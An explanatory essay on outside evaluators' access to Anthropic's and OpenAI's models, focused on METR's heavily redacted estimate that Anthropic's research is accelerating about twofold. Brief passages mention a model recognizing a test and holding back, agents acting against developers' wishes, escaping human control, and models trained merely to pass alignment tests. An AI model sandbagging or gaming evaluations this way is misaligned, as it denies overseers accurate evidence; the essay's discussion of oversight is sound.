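Outside examiners need an agreement with the developer to study a closed-weight model beyond its API. Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer arrangements in late 2026.

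Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It compares the team's role to that of examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, on narrower terms. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Deep access for evaluators is therefore partly a substitute for publishing details such as training compute.

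OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | METR publishes its own findings | Each evaluator publishes its own findings |
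| The company's powers | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organizations with different skills, including Goodfire, which specializes in the internal workings of models. Anthropic's arrangement gives one organization a broader view. METR is on both lists, so it may be able to compare the two companies, but the public now depends heavily on one nonprofit's judgment.

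How much the public can learn under these terms depends on how the companies use their right to redact. There is one detailed case to judge by.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, to help judge how soon AI might drive its own improvement.

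According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and the compute used for each type of training. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

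METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one scale. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

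Other reasonable ways of analyzing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The choice of starting date can matter even more. When Anthropic analyzed its own index in April 2026, it found that growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, which came a few months later.

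Anthropic's internal models don't fit the theory that the company made one big jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that theory. Outsiders could not have found the mismatch by testing released products, however thoroughly.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not caused by faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

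Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that rival developers could use to speed up their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing.

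The agreement limited the harm from redaction by letting METR say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, and that METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might have favored a different interpretation if they had seen the evidence.

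Redactions on this scale are not typical of METR's work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the report contained no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, except where noted. That exercise examined whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, while the November one examined how Anthropic improves its models, which is what a competitor would most like to know.

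### The August risk report

METR used the same access to check a claim Anthropic had already made publicly. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private report as less definite. The report's central estimate was a speedup of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

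The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. The policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated once Anthropic observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

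Anthropic told investors in early November that it might be about to meet the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's reports may or may not have influenced that decision.

### What one published figure would have added

Cotra tried to work out what the doubling implies about Anthropic's researchers. The reasoning shows where a compute figure would help.

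In the earlier example, compute tripled and methods improved threefold, so effective compute grew ninefold. If that happened every year, doubling the pace would mean fitting two years' growth into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If compute still only tripled each year, methods would have to improve 27-fold, or 3 × 3 × 3, which is three times their old pace. That multiple would be closer to two if compute had contributed less to the original growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

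Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so without extra compute, the work must grow by the square of the speedup. Going two to three times faster would therefore take four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the final guess to about ten times. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelve times, which gives the estimate some support, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra describes the estimate as very uncertain.

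If Anthropic had published its total compute for each year, outsiders could have replaced the first assumption with a number. They could also have checked one of METR's firmest conclusions, that compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They would still have had to trust METR on how much of the rest came from AI.

### Whether size matters

Many people who work on AI risk think model size is a distraction. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of parameters. CAISI tested whether DeepSeek's agents would run malware by giving them the opportunity, and knowing the parameter count would have added nothing to the result.

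This is right about a finished model that examiners can test properly, but it is less convincing when they can't. A test may miss an ability because the testers used the model badly or because the model recognized the test and held back. If a model took ten times as much compute as another but scores no higher on dangerous skills, examiners have a reason to recheck the result. A figure for planned compute is also available before training begins, when there is nothing to test. Some important questions, including the one METR investigated, are about the pace of progress across many models, which scale partly explains.

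A stronger objection is that a few reviewers with deep access can learn more than the public can from a published number. METR's work at Anthropic supports this. METR could not have learned about the unreleased models, the private version of the August report or the staff's accounts of how they use AI from a compute total. If a company will do only one, letting in a capable reviewer who can publish is probably more useful than releasing a parameter count.

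But those reviewers need the developer's consent. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have also provided it with access and tokens. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR avoids taking payment, but it couldn't do this work if the companies denied it access.

So far, METR doesn't seem to have softened its findings to keep its access. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticized, among other things, the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic later gave METR more access. Still, outsiders see only the criticism that METR publishes, so they wouldn't know if an evaluator had dropped a line of inquiry to avoid a quarrel. A newer organization with less of a reputation might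 also be easier to pressure. METR also said that the methods it used in a 2025 review would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

A bigger problem than dependence is that other researchers can't check the work. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no agreed standards to audit against. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. An accountant can certify a company's books in private because other accountants would apply the same rules, whereas an AI evaluator mostly offers a judgment. Cotra argues that the field can't develop standards if the evidence behind such judgments stays hidden.

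Safety is also part of the case for redaction. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing them could help every competitor, including careless ones, do the same. People who find METR's conclusion alarming have the most reason to want those details kept private. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the full evidence without giving it to rival developers, although few lawmakers could interpret it without help.

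Safety is a weaker reason to withhold a compute total. Anthropic could publish its yearly training compute as a multiple of the 2024 level, much as OpenAI plotted GPT-4's performance without revealing the FLOP used. Competitors would learn little about Anthropic's methods from this, especially if the series did not show the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Competitors already know METR's conclusion that compute is not the explanation, and the series would let everyone else check it.
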